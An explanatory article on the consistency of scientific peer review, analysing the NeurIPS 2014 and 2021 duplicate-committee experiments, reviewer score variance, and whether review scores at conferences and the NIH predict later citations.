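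The choice of model matters for François's recommendation. If quality is continuous, the committees would still disagree about papers near the cutoff wherever the conference put it. Accepting half of all submissions would lower the flip rate from about 50% to about 32%, but would not bring it near zero. The disagreement rate would rise from 26% to 32%, because the cutoff would move to the middle of the quality range, where there are more papers. Lawrence's talk also treats quality as continuous, with no clear boundary between acceptable and unacceptable papers and a cutoff that often falls where papers are most crowded.

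The experiment doesn't show bias in peer review, although François also wrote that the level of arbitrariness supported the evidence for it. Random error alone would produce the same table, and any bias the two committees shared would have made them agree more.

### How much of a score is the reviewer's own opinion

The chairs also had about 6,000 individual review scores, which hold more information than the decisions. They analysed these scores with a model that NeurIPS already used to correct for harsh and generous reviewers. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) traces this kind of correction back to 2002, when John Platt, then an area chair, introduced it. In 2014 the area chairs saw both the original and the corrected scores.

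In the model, the score that reviewer j gives paper i is

y = f + b + e

The term f is the paper's quality as all reviewers see it. The term b is the reviewer's offset, which is positive for someone who scores every paper generously and negative for someone who scores harshly. The term e is this reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. For example, if a paper with a shared quality of 5.5 goes to a reviewer who usually scores half a point too high but likes this paper a point less than most people would, the reviewer gives it a 5.

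Nobody observes the three parts separately, but the chairs could use the pattern of scores to estimate how much each one varies. Different reviewers' scores of the same paper share f, so they rise and fall together to the extent that f varies. The same reviewer's scores of different papers share b. The remaining variation comes from e. The model treats each part as an independent draw from a bell curve, so the chairs had to estimate only four numbers, the average score and the three variances.

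| Part of the score | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared quality (f) | 1.28 | 46% |
| Reviewer's offset (b) | 0.24 | 9% |
| Personal opinion (e) | 1.27 | 46% |

The offset is the only part that a conference can easily remove, and it is small. The remaining variation comes almost equally from shared quality and personal opinion, which is why Cortes and Lawrence say that 50% of the variation in quality scores was subjective. On the ten-point scale, personal opinion has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so two reviewers of the same paper would still differ by about 1.3 points on average after the correction. That is more than the one-point gap between a marginal rejection (5) and a marginal acceptance (6).

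The chairs then used the 50% figure to simulate a conference with 100,000 papers, each with a quality score shared by two committees. Simulated reviewers added their own random opinions to that score, and each committee accepted the papers with the highest average scores. With three reviewers per paper and an acceptance rate close to NeurIPS's, the accept precision was about 61% to 63%. The result depends on the number of reviewers, but even with three it is well above the 50% to 51% the real committees achieved and close to the top of Lawrence's range.

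The difference could be chance, but the duplicated papers suggest another explanation. If half of the variation in a single score is shared between reviewers, the average of three scores has a reliability of 0.75, so the two committees' average scores should have a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.54, or 0.55 after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers. With 166 papers, the margin of error around 0.54 runs from about 0.43 to 0.64, well below 0.75.

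In *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, the slides from a later talk, Lawrence treats the correlation of roughly 50% as support for the 50% split. But the split describes single scores, while the correlation is between averages of about three scores. A correlation of 0.54 between those averages implies that a single score has a reliability of just under 0.3, close to the figure from the NSF study. This suggests that about 70% of the variation in single scores is not shared with reviewers on the other committee.

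Reviewers agreed more with people on their own committee than with people on the other one. Discussion is a likely reason. The analysis used scores from September 6, after reviewers had spent weeks discussing the papers and could have changed their scores. In the NIH study, discussion increased agreement within panels but did not make different panels agree. If the same thing happened at NeurIPS, the model would have attributed the reviewers' convergence to the paper's shared quality, and the simulation would have overstated how well two committees agree.

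Price noted that any conference could estimate its randomness from the spread of its ordinary scores, without reviewing papers twice. He calculated that the 2014 result was compatible with a standard deviation in reviewers' opinions between one and four times that of the papers' quality. The chairs' model puts the ratio at about 1, while the correlation between the two committees implies about 1.6. *The Review Lottery* (2026) later used this kind of estimate on reviews from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and compared its simulated disagreement with the 25.9% from 2014. If reviewers settled their scores after talking to each other, an estimate from those scores will probably make a conference look more consistent than it is. The 2014 chairs kept dated copies of the reviews, so they could check this by refitting their model to the scores from before the discussion.

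## Rejected papers that became influential, and whether review scores predict impact

The 2014 experiment showed how often two committees disagreed, but not which was right. To find that out, researchers usually wait some years and look at what became of the papers. The most familiar evidence of this kind is stories about famous work that journals rejected.

### Famous papers that journals turned down

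Gans and Shepherd (1994), in *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, asked over 140 leading economists, including all living winners of the Nobel Prize, to describe times when journals had rejected their papers. More than 60% replied. Most of them had had papers rejected, often frequently, though a few said that no journal had ever turned them down. Klein (2010), in *Before They Were Famous*, cites George Akerlof's "Market for Lemons", about markets in which sellers know more than buyers. Three journals rejected it before a fourth published it in 1970. A journal also rejected Robert Lucas's 1972 paper on expectations and money. Akerlof and Lucas both later won the Nobel Prize.

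In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) searched the autobiographies, Nobel lectures and interviews of prizewinners in the natural sciences. He found 24 whose papers on the discoveries that later won them the prize had met resistance from editors or referees, for widely varying reasons.

| Discovery | Who rejected the paper | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Improved electrophoresis, which separates proteins with an electric field (Tiselius, 1937) | A biochemical journal | Too "physical" |
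| The citric acid cycle, by which cells get energy from food (Krebs, 1937) | *Nature* | Enough letters in hand to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks |
| A faster form of magnetic resonance spectroscopy (Ernst, 1966) | *Journal of Chemical Physics*, twice | Not original enough |
| Superfluid helium-3, a liquid that flows without friction (Lee, Osheroff and Richardson, 1972) | *Physical Review Letters* | A referee argued that the system "cannot do what the authors are suggesting" |
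| The scanning tunnelling microscope (Binnig and Rohrer, 1982) | A journal Campanario does not name | "Not interesting enough" |
| The polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA (Mullis, 1987) | *Nature* and *Science* | *Science* apparently thought it belonged in a secondary journal |

Only the helium referee said that the authors were wrong. Argument can settle that kind of objection, and the authors eventually persuaded the editor to publish the paper in the same journal. The other reasons concern space, scope, originality or interest. Referees who reject a paper on those grounds are mostly predicting what other scientists will care about, and sometimes even the authors can't predict that. Ernst later admitted that he and his co-author had not foreseen that their idea would revolutionise the field.

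These stories show that reviewers and editors sometimes reject excellent work, but not how often. Neither list counts the important papers that journals accepted right away. A selective journal also rejects most of what it receives, so even if it chose papers at random, it would reject most of the future classics it received. And economists with a grievance were probably more likely to answer Gans and Shepherd's letter.

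Hindsight makes referees look worse than they were, because history books tend to record only their mistakes. Baruch Blumberg shared the 1976 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for linking a protein in the blood, the Australia antigen, to viral hepatitis. Referees first rejected a paper on the link because it proposed another "candidate virus" when there were already many. Since nobody had yet established the cause of hepatitis, the earlier claims had presumably failed. A referee who rejected every such claim would have been right nearly every time.

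Some papers also changed between the rejection and the version that became famous. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* first rejected work on insulin by Rosalyn Yalow and her colleagues, then published it after they agreed with the editor to change some of its content. The referees had therefore judged a different manuscript, and their objections may have improved the published one. Krebs's paper is a cleaner example because he sent it straight to another journal, which published it within two months, so the rejection did little harm.

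### Following every submission

To measure how well a journal selects papers, researchers have to follow every manuscript submitted to it. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted about ten years earlier to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them. In all, 808 were eventually published somewhere, so the researchers could compare their citations.

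On average the journals chose well. Papers that editors rejected without review (desk rejections) later received fewer citations than papers rejected after review. Papers with lower reviewer scores also received fewer citations, whether or not the journals accepted them. But the journals rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them by desk rejection.

The journals' failure to accept any of the 14 top papers doesn't show that they did worse than chance. A lottery that picked 62 of the 808 published papers would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. But the journals probably didn't do much better than chance on these papers either. If they had been three times as likely to accept a top paper as an average one, they would have missed all 14 only about 3% of the time.

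The desk rejections are also weaker evidence than they seem, because 77% of all the manuscripts were desk-rejected by at least one of the journals. Editors made those decisions without referees. Fiona Godlee, then editor-in-chief of the *BMJ*, replied that such rejections were not necessarily mistakes, because an excellent biotechnology paper might fall outside the journal's clinical focus. She also did not want editors to chase citations.

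Studies of other journals found a pattern similar to Siler and colleagues' averages. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* followed submissions to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. The 128 accepted articles averaged 8.1 citations over three years, compared with 5.2 for all submissions, including those never published. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, rejected manuscripts received on average 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that later published them. This comparison is more informative because it is between papers in the same journal, so the prestige of the journal that rejected them can't explain the gap.

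Siler and colleagues suggest that review methods that raise the average quality of published work may also increase the risk of rejecting outstanding papers. A rough test of this comes from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where academy members could publish through a separate track while other authors went through standard peer review. As The Scientist reports, David Rand and Thomas Pfeiffer compared the citations of more than 2,600 papers from 2004 and 2005. The members' papers received fewer citations on average, but the most cited tenth of them received significantly more than the most cited tenth of the others. Lighter review may have let through more bad papers and more exceptional ones. Academy members, who are eminent scientists, may also produce more exceptional papers regardless of how they are reviewed.

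### NeurIPS papers seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence tracked all submissions to the 2014 conference, including those that only one committee had reviewed. They looked up the 414 accepted papers on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, and took the logarithm of one plus each paper's citations so that a few very highly cited papers would not dominate. For the 1,264 rejected papers, they searched for papers with similar titles whose authors included the submission's contact author. They found 680, of which 427 had appeared at other venues, 177 existed only as preprints on arXiv and 76 only as files elsewhere online.

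Other venues soon accepted many of the rejected papers. AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, accepted the most, at 72. Its deadline was six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions, so many of these authors can't have revised much.

Reviewers in 2014 gave each paper a quality score, which was the main basis for decisions, and an impact score. The impact score had two values, depending on whether the reviewer thought the paper could have a major impact on part of the community. Reviewers also rated their confidence in each review. Cortes and Lawrence compared all three ratings with later citations and, for papers reviewed twice, with the other committee's score.

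| Score | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with citations, accepted papers | Correlation with citations, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.16 | not reported |
| Reviewer's confidence | 0.39 | 0.25 | not reported |

The committees agreed more on quality than on any other score, but quality was the weakest predictor of an accepted paper's later citations. Its correlation with citations was indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.05. The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence, which is meant to describe the reviewer and not the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects a paper's clarity. Clear papers would make reviewers surer of their reviews and be easier for other researchers to use and cite.

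Some of the rejected papers received hundreds or thousands of citations, and the most cited of them has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded from these results that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

The second half of that conclusion depends on comparing groups with different ranges of scores. Accepted papers nearly all score well, so their scores vary little, which weakens any correlation with citations. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate it with a test that the psychologist Thorndike developed to select trainee pilots. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training across all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores.

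One can estimate how much of the gap at NeurIPS comes from this. If scores and citations follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r across all submissions, the correlation within a group chosen by score is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of scores within the group divided by the standard deviation across all submissions. If the conference had accepted exactly the top quarter by score, u would be about 0.49 for the accepted papers and 0.73 for the rejected ones. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then imply about 0.29 across all submissions and about 0.15 among accepted papers.

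The actual figure for accepted papers was 0.05, so restriction of range explains less than half of the gap between 0.05 and 0.22. The rest of the gap is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance. This calculation is rough because area chairs did not simply accept the papers with the highest scores. Even so, the claim that reviewers are worse at judging strong papers now looks much less certain.

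Reviewers weren't especially good at identifying poor papers either. Among rejected papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in citations. A rejected paper that scored above the median for this group had only about a 57% chance of having above-median citations. The true relationship may be stronger, because the search missed 584 rejected papers, many of them probably weak papers that their authors had abandoned. Or it may be weaker, because rejected papers with better scores may have reached better venues and gained readers that way.

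### Evidence from other conferences

Later data from other machine learning conferences are consistent with review carrying some information about strong papers. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.148 between average score and citation rate for 4,920 accepted ICLR papers, very close to what restriction of range would predict from the 2014 data. It reports a negligible correlation for NeurIPS. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 for the 1,000 most cited of 5,567 accepted papers. These correlations are low, but they come from papers that had already passed review, and the *ReviewGuard* sample also has a restricted range of citations.

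Review scores predict citations better when the sample includes rejected papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranked 126 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 by their reviewers' scores. The top ten included five of the 13 most cited papers, while a random ten would have included about one. The sample contains only papers with at least one citation and a standard identifier, and the papers had little time to collect citations.

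*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) covers submissions to ICML 2023, another large machine learning conference. The conference accepted 15 of the 22 papers that had passed 150 citations, a far higher rate than the roughly one in four submissions that large machine learning conferences tend to accept. But it still rejected seven, about a third of the most influential papers in the group.

The same study compared review scores with authors' rankings of their own submissions. The rankings separated the highly cited papers from the rest better than the scores did, even among papers with similar scores. This is plausible, since authors know their work better than a reviewer who spends a few hours on it. But authors also choose which of their papers to promote in talks and build on in later work, which may have increased citations to the papers they ranked highly.

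### The dispute over grant scores at the NIH

The largest test of whether review scores predict impact comes from grants. Li and Agha (2015), annotated in Science in the Classroom as *Does peer review choose the best science?*, studied 137,215 research project grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Each application had a percentile score that ranked it against others the same committee reviewed, with lower percentiles being better. The study left out rejected applications because funding itself helps researchers publish more, so the funded group would look better regardless of how reviewers had chosen it.

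Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, produced 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. These figures compare applicants with similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions, so reviewers' scores reflected more than a good CV. The relationship was steepest among the best scores. It was also stronger for the most cited work, with the same difference in score corresponding to 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations.

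Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse than that. Within this group, the score explained less than 1% of the variation in citations. A random grant from the more cited half would have a better score than one from the less cited half only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, 17% had produced no citations.

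The two results are compatible. Fang and colleagues estimate that each additional percentile point goes with 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point gap goes with almost 100 fewer, compared with an average of 291 per grant in the full data. But citations vary so much between grants, with a standard deviation of 574, that a difference of 100 is nearly useless for predicting how many a single grant will receive. Li and Agha describe the average difference between groups of grants, which matters to an agency that funds thousands of them, while Fang and colleagues describe how often the score would pick the better of two proposals, which matters more to an applicant just below the cutoff.

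The studies differ on where the score stops being informative. Fang and colleagues found that grants with percentiles of 0 to 2 received significantly more citations than the rest, but found no such difference from 3 upwards. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes this result as "essentially no signal" between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, the range where funding cutoffs usually fall.

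The comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. A percentile passed the test only if its grants differed from those at every worse percentile, including the next one. Each percentile has about 4,900 grants, so if citations vary as much as they do in the full data, the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations. A steady decline of 9.6 citations per point would therefore usually go undetected. But part of the decline may have nothing to do with the reviewers, because recent grants tend to have better scores and recent papers receive more citations. Li and Agha allowed for this by comparing grants from the same committee and year, and still found a clear relationship between scores and citations.

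Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH's own review centre, thought that no study of funded grants could settle whether review scores predict impact. About 97% of the funded applications they examined had percentiles of 30 or better, so there were very few poorly scored projects for comparison. Institutes had also chosen about 15% of the grants out of score order, presumably because something in them looked promising despite the score. The institutes then negotiated changes to budgets and plans, so the project that produced the papers was often different from the one the reviewers had scored.

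Restriction of range is a flaw if the aim is to find out whether peer review is better than no review, because leaving out the worst applications hides most of what reviewers do. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. But the restriction is appropriate for studying how reviewers choose between applications that all deserve funding, since they make that choice within the same narrow range. Within that range, NIH scores are a poor guide to which grant will receive more citations, however well they might predict citations across all applications.

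The range also helps explain an apparent conflict with the NeurIPS study. Li and Agha found no evidence that scores screen out research that goes on to receive few citations, and found that differences among the best scores were the most informative. Cortes and Lawrence concluded the reverse. Li and Agha's data contain no rejected applications, so they lack the weak proposals that reviewers had screened out, whereas Cortes and Lawrence could follow just over half of the papers NeurIPS rejected.

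### Why citations are a poor yardstick

All of these studies treat citations as a sign of merit, which Lindner and Nakamura give several reasons to doubt. Authors tend to cite papers that help them persuade readers, so studies with strong positive results collect more citations than equally relevant studies with weak ones. Some findings with more than 1,000 citations did not hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Cortes and Lawrence add that citations don't show whether a company or a government used the result.

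Acceptance may raise citations, because researchers are more likely to read and trust a paper from a respected venue. If so, comparing accepted and rejected papers will make reviewers look more accurate than they are, since their decisions will have caused part of the difference. Correlations between scores and citations among accepted papers avoid most of this problem, but they cover a narrower range of scores, which tends to weaken them. The effect would also make the rejected papers that became famous more impressive, because they gathered their citations without that advantage.

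Shared bias is harder to remove because the people who cite a machine learning paper come from the same community as its reviewers. If both groups neglect an unfashionable subject, a paper's low review score will seem to have predicted its low impact.

Review decisions appear to predict impact even less well when it is measured by disruption instead of citation count. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses the network of citations to estimate how disruptive each paper was. The 8,586 accepted ICLR papers and 13,716 rejected ones had almost identical average scores, and the rejected papers were slightly more likely to be in the most disruptive tenth. But the result depends on whether the measure captures disruption, and there is no definitive test of that either.

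A conference could measure how much acceptance itself adds to a paper's citations by accepting some borderline papers by lottery and tracking the winners and losers. Any later difference in citations between the two groups would come from acceptance, not merit. The 2014 NeurIPS experiment can't be used this way because the conference accepted every duplicated paper that either committee had wanted.

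## The NeurIPS 2021 experiment and estimates since

NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, and researchers often complained that its reviewing had become noisier as it grew. To test this, the 2021 program chairs repeated the 2014 experiment with about five times as many papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and results.

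### How the chairs changed the design

In 2014 the chairs split the whole program committee in half, but in 2021 they made a separate split for each paper in the experiment. They chose 10% of submissions at random and assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then created a second copy of each paper on OpenReview, the reviewing website, and randomly divided its area chairs and reviewers between the copies. The two area chairs worked under different senior area chairs, and the system barred anyone invited later to review one copy from handling the other.

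The program chairs did not tell the committees about the experiment, whereas in 2014 the area chairs knew which papers were duplicated. To hide the copies, the OpenReview team gave them identification numbers left over from withdrawn submissions. Authors learned about the experiment just before the first reviews came out. The program chairs asked them to answer each set of reviews independently and to keep the experiment confidential.

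As in 2014, the conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted to accept it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. This rule added 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. The results cover the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out.

### What the two committees decided

| | First committee accepts | First committee rejects | Total |
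|---|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepts | 99 | 96 | 195 |
| Second committee rejects | 107 | 462 | 569 |
| Authors withdrew the paper | – | – | 118 |
| Total | 206 | 558 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, with 107 accepted only by one committee and 96 only by the other. On average they accepted 22.7% of papers, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Both committees accepted 99 papers, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Kappa is 1 − 23.0/35.1, or about 0.345, close to the 0.33 found in 2014.

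The two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper, so the flip rate was 50.6% and the accept precision was 49.4%. The 2014 figures were the reverse, with a flip rate of 49.4% and an accept precision of 50.6% (44 of 87). *The Review Lottery* warns that the two 50.6% figures are easy to confuse. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

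The chairs counted the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, although no committee decided on them. Both committees would probably have rejected most of them. Without these papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6% (203 of 764) and kappa is 0.31, while the flip rate stays the same.

Beygelzimer and colleagues reasonably concluded that there was no evidence that review had become noisier with scale, but the 2014 sample was too small for a sensitive comparison. Given the size of both samples, the disagreement rate could have fallen by as much as about 10 percentage points or risen by as much as about 4.

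The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 when the first reviews came out and 0.586 at the end. In between, reviewers read the authors' replies and discussed the papers, which brought the committees hardly any closer. With three or four reviewers per committee, the final correlation implies a reliability of 0.26 to 0.32 for a single reviewer, about the same as in 2014 and in the NSF study.

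Ordinary reviews give a similar figure. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measured how often two sets of reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. The two sets agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, this implies a single-reviewer reliability of about a third.

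One weakness of the 2021 design is that some authors did not treat the two copies equally. Some told the chairs they would reply in detail only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented only on that copy. This may be why the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers but 25.8% of the others, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Neglecting one copy could also create disagreements between the committees, but the conference accepted only two of the 50 papers, so this group can have added very few of the 203 disagreements. That count does not capture smaller differences in effort, such as a shorter reply to one committee.

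### Why a stricter conference would be more arbitrary

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and gives a few of the best a spotlight or an oral presentation. Area chairs also marked which posters they would be willing to reject and which rejected papers they would be willing to accept. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these choices to work out what would have happened at four levels of selectivity.

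| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Flip rate | Flip rate of a lottery | Kappa | Flip rate if only the cutoff moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 89% | 97% | 0.08 | 76% |
| All except posters marked as possible rejections | 16.0% | 63% | 84% | 0.25 | 57% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 51% | 77% | 0.35 | 51% |
| Actual decisions plus rejections marked as possible acceptances | 34.4% | 43% | 66% | 0.35 | 42% |

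If the conference had accepted only orals and spotlights, one committee would have chosen 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. The chairs' first report, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, described this overlap as only 3% better than chance. The later paper's figure is 8%, which matches the counts.

Part of the rise in the flip rate would occur even in a lottery, but kappa also fell. A paper usually reaches the top 3% of a committee's list partly because its reviewers liked it more than most reviewers would. The higher the cutoff, the more a paper needs this kind of luck, which it is unlikely to have again with another committee.

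The last column of the table shows how large this effect should be under the continuous-quality model that also fits the 2014 results. The model reproduces the actual decisions when the correlation between the two committees' scores is set to 0.56, and the other rows change only the cutoff. It predicts that the committees would have shared about six orals and spotlights, not three. The shortfall could be chance because the numbers are so small. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that committees choose highlights partly for their interest to a broad audience, a judgment that may be more subjective than scoring a paper.

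All six papers that one committee chose as orals were also accepted by the other, though only as posters. If each had faced the usual 51% chance of rejection, all six would have been accepted less than 2% of the time. Spotlights had no such advantage, since the other committee rejected 26 of 48.

Accepting more papers would have lowered the flip rate from 51% to 43%, but a lottery's flip rate would also have fallen, and kappa would not have changed. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a higher acceptance rate might not make decisions appreciably less arbitrary. The disagreement rate would have risen from 23.0% to 29.4%, so more papers' outcomes would have depended on which committee reviewed them. The coin-toss model fits the 2021 totals if about 54% of papers are sure rejections, but it predicts a flip rate of only 25% at this looser cutoff, where the continuous model does much better.

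These comparisons depend on the area chairs' marks, which were not always up to date. In at least nine cases, an area chair apparently marked a poster as a possible rejection and later rejected it without changing the mark.

### What the committees said about their disagreements

After the decisions, the chairs showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 disputed papers what the other committee had written. The chairs received feedback on 99 of the papers, but from both committees on only 18. In 48% of the responses, the respondents considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

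The 48% suggests that many of the disagreements were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues recalculated the disagreement rate, counting two decisions as consistent if one committee rejected a paper and the other accepted it as a poster that could be dropped, or if one accepted it as a poster and the other marked its rejection as reversible. The rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. But committees deciding at random would also agree more often under this rule, and Beygelzimer and colleagues give no random baseline for it. A close call also matters just as much to the author, because the paper is still either accepted or rejected. Some disagreements were not close. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

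When people saw a real disagreement, they took their own side more than six times as often as the other side. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that opinions are hard to change once formed, that borderline papers appeal to different people, and that the chairs who answered the survey may have been more diligent than those who didn't.

In some cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as very similar earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. The 2014 chairs looked for such fatal flaws and found none, but they had only 43 disputed papers to check. In 2021, the conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them as a spotlight, because each had a fatal flaw. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two more papers, which the conference eventually accepted after setting conditions.

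These are the only cases in either experiment that show one committee was wrong, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste. Four out of 203 is a small share, but it doesn't include errors that both committees missed.

Reviewers were even less consistent about ethics. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

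### Whether the committees raised the same points

Two committees could reach the same decision for different reasons, or opposite decisions after noticing the same things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, using the 298 duplicated papers whose reviews are public. They used a language model to split the 2,319 reviews into separate claims and match the claims that made the same point.

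The model matched only 34% of reviewers' claims to claims in the other committee's reviews, even allowing for different levels of detail, and only 12% matched exactly. Claims about overall merit, such as that the techniques looked incremental, matched more often (40%) than specific claims about what the paper contained (31%). A committee of three or four raised a little over half of the points made by all of a paper's reviewers combined.

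Agreement was also a poor sign that a criticism was right. A language model checked the claims about 101 of the papers against the published text. Of the specific claims it judged, 18% were contradicted by the text, and claims that both committees made were wrong about as often as claims that only one made. Area chairs' notes explaining their decisions repeated 6% of the points raised by one reviewer, 27% of those raised by two and 57% of those raised by three or more. Among points raised by the same number of reviewers, the notes repeated correct and incorrect ones at similar rates.

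Some of these criticisms may have been right when the reviewers made them, because authors could revise their papers after acceptance. For example, if a reviewer pointed out a missing citation and the authors added it, the model would mark the criticism as wrong. Liu and colleagues could not obtain the original submissions, so they don't know how often this happened. Their sample also leaves out every paper that both committees rejected, and reviewers may have agreed more about what was wrong with those.

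### Authors who disagree about their own papers

Reviewers spend only a few hours on a paper, so their disagreement might be due to haste. Authors know their papers much better. Soon after the 2021 submission deadline, the conference chairs and several colleagues surveyed the authors for *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh et al., 2022). The researchers asked everyone with more than one submission to rank their papers by scientific contribution.

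When two co-authors ranked the same two papers and neither called it a tie, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had preferred the rejected one 34% of the time.

Two NeurIPS committees would agree on the order of papers about as often as the co-authors did. If the committees' average scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.586, they would put a random pair of papers in opposite orders about 30% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because papers by the same people may be closer in quality than two random submissions.

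Rastogi and colleagues conclude that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard or impossible, because co-authors sometimes disagree about which of their joint papers is better. Many statistical models of peer review, including those used for the 2014 experiment, assume that each paper has a true quality, and Rastogi and colleagues argue that authors should know it if anyone does. But co-authors may disagree for reasons that have little to do with quality. A student who spent a year on one paper and a week on the other may overrate the first, while the supervisor may not. Co-authors also agreed 68% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance, so their rankings have something in common. Only about a third of the requested rankings came back, and the authors who answered may differ from those who did not.

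The survey also showed that authors were far too optimistic. The median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, even though the question included the NeurIPS acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%. Among papers given more than a 35% chance, those with higher predictions were not more likely to be accepted.

### Estimates from ordinary reviews

No later conference appears to have sent papers to two full committees. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a paper on redesigning review, still starts from the two NeurIPS experiments. ICML ran a large randomised experiment in 2026, but it varied the rules on reviewers' use of language models and did not duplicate reviews (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). One obstacle is the extra work, since the 2021 experiment increased the program committee's workload by about 10%. The same experiment would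 add proportionally less work at a larger conference, however. Duplicating 882 papers would have covered only about 4% of the submissions to NeurIPS in 2025.

Inconsistency can also be estimated from ordinary reviews, as Price suggested after the 2014 experiment. *The Review Lottery*, an October 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Feilian Huang, does this for ICLR from 2017 to 2025, using 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews.

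1. For each year, a statistical model treats every score as the paper's quality plus a reviewer's error, rounded to that year's rating scale. The model estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from quality, and the answer ranges from 38% to 58%.
2. A second model learns from past decisions how likely ICLR was to accept a paper with a given average score and spread of scores.
3. A simulation gives each paper two new sets of reviews, turns each set into a decision and counts how often the two decisions differ.

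With the number of reviewers ICLR used, the simulated committees disagree on 20% to 25% of papers. This is close to the 23.0% at NeurIPS but implies much more agreement beyond chance. In recent years ICLR has accepted about 40% of the papers that reached a decision, and at that rate two committees accepting papers at random would disagree on 48%. Kappa would therefore be about 0.5.

The method is probably too optimistic. Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, in which the NeurIPS committees disagreed on 26.6% of the 764 papers that got a decision, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 30%. At the same acceptance rate, the model for ICLR 2021 gives 24.0% disagreement with three reviewers per committee, which is consistent with the experiment, but only 21.9% with four, which is not. Public reviews suggest that NeurIPS papers usually had four reviewers that year, so the four-reviewer comparison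 is probably fairer.

Two features of the method could explain the failure. ICLR's public scores were recorded after reviewers' discussion, so they may overstate reviewers' agreement, as the 2014 scores probably did. The simulation also always gives papers with the same scores the same decision, but real area chairs differ. When Huang allowed decisions to vary at random, disagreement with four reviewers rose to 25.7%, within the experiment's range.

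The test is also better at detecting a model that overstates how much of the variation in scores comes from quality than one that understates it. When Huang set that share to 70%, simulated disagreement fell to 11.5% and the model clearly failed. With the share at 20%, about half the fitted value, disagreement was 25.6% and the model passed. So the experiment can't rule out that ICLR's reviewers are much noisier than estimated.

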